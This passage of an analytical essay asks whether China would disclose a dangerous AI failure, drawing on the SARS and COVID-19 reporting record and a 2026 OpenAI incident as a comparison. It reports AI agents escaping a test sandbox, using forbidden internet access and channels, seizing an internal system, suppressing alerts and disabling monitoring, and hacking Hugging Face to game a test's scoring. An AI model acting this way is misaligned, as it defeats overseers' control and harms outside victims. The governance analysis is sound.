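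According to a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it did not release its findings. If the reports are right, the company has information about dangerous abilities that outsiders cannot check. An unpublished test is still better than none, because staff at least know what to watch for.

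Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, also signed the international commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, which included publishing a safety framework. None of the three had published one when Zhang and colleagues wrote. Eight of the 20 signatories, including Western companies, had published nothing.

Research institutes disclose more than the companies do. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can halt a model's development or release. In November 2025, the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported on 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Qwen. It rated two of them high risk, partly because of concern that people without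 expertise could use such models to produce complete attack code.

Foreign testing has also exposed failures. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox that the UK's AI Security Institute was using to test it. Outsiders can run such tests because Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company keeps for internal use.

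Chinese authorities sometimes warn the public about AI. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national cybersecurity emergency team warned that the agent might misinterpret instructions and delete emails or important business data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. OpenClaw was already in wide use and anyone could examine its code, so officials would have gained little by keeping quiet.

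## What the outbreak record suggests about a dangerous AI failure in China

As of late July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading AI developers to have publicly disclosed that a model had escaped its containment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED adds that the lack of disclosures from others, including Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese companies, does not mean they have had no incidents. Without a disclosed Chinese case, SARS and COVID-19 are the closest precedents. But an AI laboratory differs from a hospital in ways that affect who would learn of a failure and who could make it public.

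### The case for expecting concealment

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, make the pessimistic case in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). They argue that AI accidents are most dangerous in China, partly because of what can cause them there: the government's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and the public's unusual optimism about AI. Nearly four in five Chinese people believed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

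Drexel and Kelley also argue that after an accident, officials would rather hide bad news than risk their jobs by reporting it, so a small failure has time to grow. They cite SARS, COVID-19 and the contaminated-blood scandal of the 1990s, in which at least a million people caught HIV. Local officials suppressed evidence of the scandal for years, and many of them were later promoted.

These examples show that Chinese officials do conceal disasters, but not how often. Drexel and Kelley chose cases that went badly and left out H7N9, which China reported to the WHO much sooner than it had reported SARS.

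They also describe a "disaster amnesia", in which the state suppresses news of accidents so thoroughly that nobody can demand better safety. SARS fits this description poorly, because the government spent $850 million, by their figure, on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up, and it rewrote the reporting rules. But it did little about the career risk of reporting bad news. If China repeated that mistake with AI, it would have detailed incident rules and expensive monitoring, but engineers and officials would still have good reason to keep quiet.

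In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, published by the newsletter China-Russia Report, Kelley said that Chinese whistleblowers have "essentially no protections" and rarely manage to alert the public. Potential whistleblowers can therefore expect a severe backlash and little effect. Kelley's description is now too strong for health, where the 2025 laws protect people who report outbreaks to the authorities, but China's AI incident rules contain no similar protection.

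Zhang and colleagues later made more hopeful use of the parallel, proposing that China bring AI into the emergency system it has built since the early 2000s, which already covers epidemics. They compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Developers would test models for dangerous abilities at set intervals and decide beforehand what precautions each result requires. This would depend less on someone volunteering bad news after an accident, though the company would still have to report its test results honestly. But the system they want to extend failed in Wuhan. Yang writes that the disease-reporting network was still subject to politics despite its sophisticated technology.

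### The four steps in an AI laboratory

Doctors noticed both diseases fairly quickly, so detection was not the main failure in either outbreak. Engineers at a Chinese laboratory are probably just as capable of noticing a problem, but their task may be harder because, unlike viruses, some AI agents have interfered with the systems that monitor them. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Such interference makes late detection a risk in any country.

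People can also misread what they detect. Yang argues that officials and experts in Wuhan had plenty of data by New Year, including several genome sequences, but interpreted it too narrowly because they expected a disease caught from animals at the market. Engineers used to models cheating on tests might likewise record a model's escape as another case of cheating.

The outbreaks are the strongest reason for pessimism about reporting upward. A military AI laboratory would be in much the same position as Beijing's army hospitals in 2003, because incidents involving state secrets follow separate reporting rules. In a private company, managers could hold a report back as Wuhan's hospital managers did, though how long they would do so is conjecture. The silences lasted about three weeks in Wuhan and seven in Beijing, but rising numbers of patients helped to end them, and an AI failure may produce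 nothing comparable.

In both outbreaks, officials fully warned the public only after outsiders had exposed the problem. In January 2020 they waited even after the NHC had told provinces to prepare for a pandemic, so Beijing might know about an AI failure and still not warn the public. However, a warning about an escaped model would be less useful to the public than one about a virus. Families in Wuhan could have used a warning to avoid crowds, but network operators most need to know about an escaped model, and officials could alert them privately. Such a partial warning seems more likely than full disclosure or complete silence.

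The prospects are worst for notifying other countries. In 2020, China withheld the virus's genome for about a week despite a treaty duty to inform WHO. No such treaty exists for AI, and no international body is responsible for asking about AI failures. The outbreak record therefore suggests that a foreign government would learn of a Chinese AI failure mainly from victims in its own country or from its intelligence services.

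### Replies to the pessimists

China's leaders have acted quickly once they accepted that a danger was real. The authorities closed Wuhan less than three days after Xi Jinping's first public comments on the outbreak. Shutting down a few data centres would be much easier than closing a city. Quick action could therefore make up for late reporting if the failure develops slowly, for example if a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model it has not yet released.

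China's quick mobilisation would help less if an AI failure developed quickly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A government that needs three weeks to accept the danger and three days to act would not respond until such an attack was over. We cannot learn from the outbreaks how fast an AI failure would do harm, so we cannot use them to judge how much quick mobilisation would help.

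China has emergency rules in place before any known AI disaster, which is a real advantage over 2003, when the law did not yet cover SARS. Drexel and Kelley anticipated this argument and replied that Beijing's AI rules mostly served to keep companies obedient and suppress threatening information. Their reply is now dated, since official guidance covers loss of control. But Wuhan's hospitals also had clear deadlines in 2019, and disclosure was still delayed. The AI rules show that officials have thought about the danger, and the first serious test will be whether a company follows them when doing so would hurt it.

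Chinese officials and scientists also speak openly about losing control of AI, even during the kind of political meeting thought to discourage bad news. AI Safety in China reports that at the March 2026 two sessions, the head of the security company Qi-Anxin warned that AI could escape human control, and the industry minister said people must keep control of it. Miao Wei, a former minister, called for regular AI emergency drills in People's Daily.

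But discussing a general danger is easier than admitting a particular failure, as the Wuhan mayor's work report showed in January 2020. The 2026 speeches show that AI safety is an acceptable subject, but they don't show that a delegate could name a company whose model had escaped.

The scientists' views may matter more than the speeches. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, signed a 2024 statement urging governments to prepare for AI emergencies. Both are now prominent in the China AI Safety and Development Association. In 2003 and 2020, it took a respected doctor to make the official story hard to maintain, and people like Yao and Xue could do the same for AI if they saw the evidence. Their association may not give them access to that evidence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a coalition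 that advises the government and represents China abroad, rather than a new agency to govern AI.

### Victims, witnesses and blame

People outside officials' control, such as Jiang Yanyong, helped end the main periods of official silence in both outbreaks. Scientists in Thailand could also examine the COVID-19 virus without China's permission. An AI failure would have similar witnesses only if it affected someone outside the laboratory where it happened.

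A company can investigate and publish its findings when a model breaks into its systems, but it may not know who is responsible. When Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, the company did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its investigation had turned up a clue, the name of an OpenAI server.

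A Chinese company would have another reason not to admit such an attack. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". In that case, Chaudhry expected an indictment or sanctions. If a Chinese model broke into an American company, US officials might not believe that it had acted alone, and they might take an honest admission for a spy agency's excuse. This is conjecture, but it resembles the dispute over COVID-19's origins, in which fear of blame probably contributed to records being withheld for years.

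If the failure stays inside the laboratory, only employees will witness it. They could tell friends at other companies, and Li Wenliang's message shows how quickly news can spread between colleagues. But Li's classmates had a personal reason to pass on the warning, because they were treating patients and could catch the disease. An engineer who hears of a contained failure at another company has less reason to risk passing on the news. The outbreak record therefore suggests that outsiders probably wouldn't learn of near misses, although these would give other developers the earliest warning.

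### Few developers, with Beijing watching

China has thousands of hospitals but only a few companies building the most advanced models, so Beijing could follow each company closely. A company's report also passes through fewer offices than a hospital's did in 2019. The local incentives that did so much damage in Wuhan may therefore matter less. However, most companies still report first to a provincial office, and provincial leaders may want to protect a successful local firm.

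A short reporting chain also has fewer people who can get the news out if someone blocks it. In Wuhan, several hospitals reported cases separately, and notices sent to all of them soon leaked. The managers of a single AI company could stop all news of a failure on their own.

Close supervision also gives Beijing a share of the blame. In both outbreaks, central leaders could dismiss local officials and take credit for fixing the problem. They could not do that as easily if they had funded the AI program, set its goals and approved its schedule. The NHC's conduct in January 2020, when it banned laboratories from publishing on the virus and kept its pandemic preparations from the public, is therefore the better precedent for a state-directed program. With a shorter reporting chain, Beijing might learn of a failure sooner while the rest of the world remained no better informed.

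Rivalry with the United States adds to the pressure for secrecy. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yao et al. (2026) call security risks a "bottom-line issue" but find that governments have shifted their emphasis towards development. They also argue that competition between the great powers is fragmenting AI governance. Admitting an accident could show a rival how capable a Chinese model was, or give Washington a reason for tighter restrictions. Drexel and Kelley recommend limiting the flow of easily weaponised AI research to China and monitoring Chinese laboratories for safety problems. These measures are sensible if concealment is likely, but a company that expects new restrictions after every admission has less reason to disclose an accident.

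### Whether a launch date would act like the two sessions

The date of a political meeting is usually fixed months ahead, and every official in the city or province faces it at once. A launch date matters mainly to one company, whose managers can postpone it. Most people should therefore feel less pressure to hide bad news before a launch than before a political meeting, though this may not be true of the few who know about the problem.

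An AI failure near a product launch could also stay hidden longer than an outbreak near a political meeting. Officials have less reason to hide an outbreak once the meeting ends, whereas a company that discloses an earlier failure after the launch also has to admit that it released the model anyway. Annual accounts limit how long a listed company can hold back bad news, but AI developers in China have no similar yearly deadline for disclosing failed safety tests.

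The pressure to delay disclosing a failure would be greatest if officials had promised a launch in time for a political event. The next Party congress is due in autumn 2027, and evidence from Chinese share prices suggests that companies hold back more bad news before a congress than before the yearly sessions. None of the studies of political timing covers AI launches, so applying their findings to AI is reasoning by analogy.

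### How OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in is a comparison case from a country with neither the two sessions nor a Party hierarchy. The table traces how it was disclosed, based mainly on OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
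| 27 June | Security staff trace an alert to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data were affected |
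| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI worked out its role partly by accident. Willison explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The two companies then realised they were investigating the same incident.

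OpenAI informed the public one day after making the connection, much faster than Chinese officials did in either outbreak. The delays came earlier, in detecting the problem and reporting it upward. Staff had seen warning signs eight weeks before the announcement, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

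OpenAI's staff seem to have misjudged these signs, and nothing in the company's account suggests that they hid them out of fear. Ignorance rather than fear also explained most of the unreported cases in the 2016 Anhui test. If a Chinese company had a similar eight weeks, foreign observers would probably suspect a cover-up, perhaps wrongly.

The evidence about who knew what comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Two outside organisations, the evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose the dates the three investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. They spent six days at the company instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited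 them back twice. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

Those terms gave the investigators much better access than WHO had in Beijing in early April 2003. But METR, like WHO, needed the consent of the organisation it was examining, and WHO's public praise of China in January 2020 probably reflected that dependence. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Investigators who need an invitation will face this pressure in any country.

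OpenAI's disclosures were also incomplete. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that all the evidence suggested the models were fixated on solving the test. METR later found that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could fool the scoring system. The first statement was probably an honest mistake, because OpenAI had only just begun to investigate. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the technical report also left out the instructions researchers gave the agents.

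### What American law and outside pressure added

California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. According to KQED, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that when the law does apply, companies normally have 15 days to tell the state, and their reports are exempt from public records requests. An American developer could therefore comply with this law without telling the public about an incident.

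OpenAI's announcement was voluntary in that sense, but silence would have been risky because Hugging Face had already published its account and reported the attack to law enforcement. The case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done without an outside victim.

OpenAI's later disclosures are more informative on that point. In September, it described six more incidents in the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October, it disclosed another four, including two that it rated "critical" but found and disclosed only months after they happened (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

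California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company acknowledged more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly, Xinhua reports. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor or still under investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" and that California was singling it out for a problem found at every major laboratory, according to Boone. If California's figures are right, the public would not have learned of about two-thirds of the incidents without a government investigation.

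Late internal reporting and selective disclosure are not unique to China. Drexel and Kelley conceded in 2023 that AI disasters could happen anywhere and that the United States faced a high risk of damaging failures.

The clearer difference is how much pressure outsiders could apply after the first announcement. Within days, other AI executives publicly demanded details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general then served a subpoena and sued. Beijing can investigate at least as forcefully, as it did in the capital's hospitals in April 2003, but it does so when the leadership decides to. A Chinese journalist or provincial prosecutor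 could not easily force an investigation of a program the leadership wanted to protect.

### Signs that Chinese reporting works

New rules and successful drills would be weak evidence, because China had both before Wuhan. Better signs would involve companies or officials accepting some embarrassment:

- The CAC publishes regular counts of AI incidents, including escapes that did no damage, with the dates of discovery and reporting.
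- Reports continue at the usual rate around the two sessions, a Party congress or a major launch.
- A company discloses a serious failure that no outsider had noticed.
- An employee raises an alarm that turns out to be false and keeps the job.
- Outside investigators can examine the original records and publish conclusions that the company dislikes.
- A Chinese developer tells a foreign victim about a break-in before the victim identifies the source.

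A very low number of reported AI incidents in China would be a bad sign. By late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour, according to Parekh's *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026), which cites Axios. Most of these episodes may be trivial, and Chinese companies may run fewer tests. But if Chinese developers were using similar agents and reported almost no incidents, the most likely explanation would be that they were not looking for them or not telling anyone.
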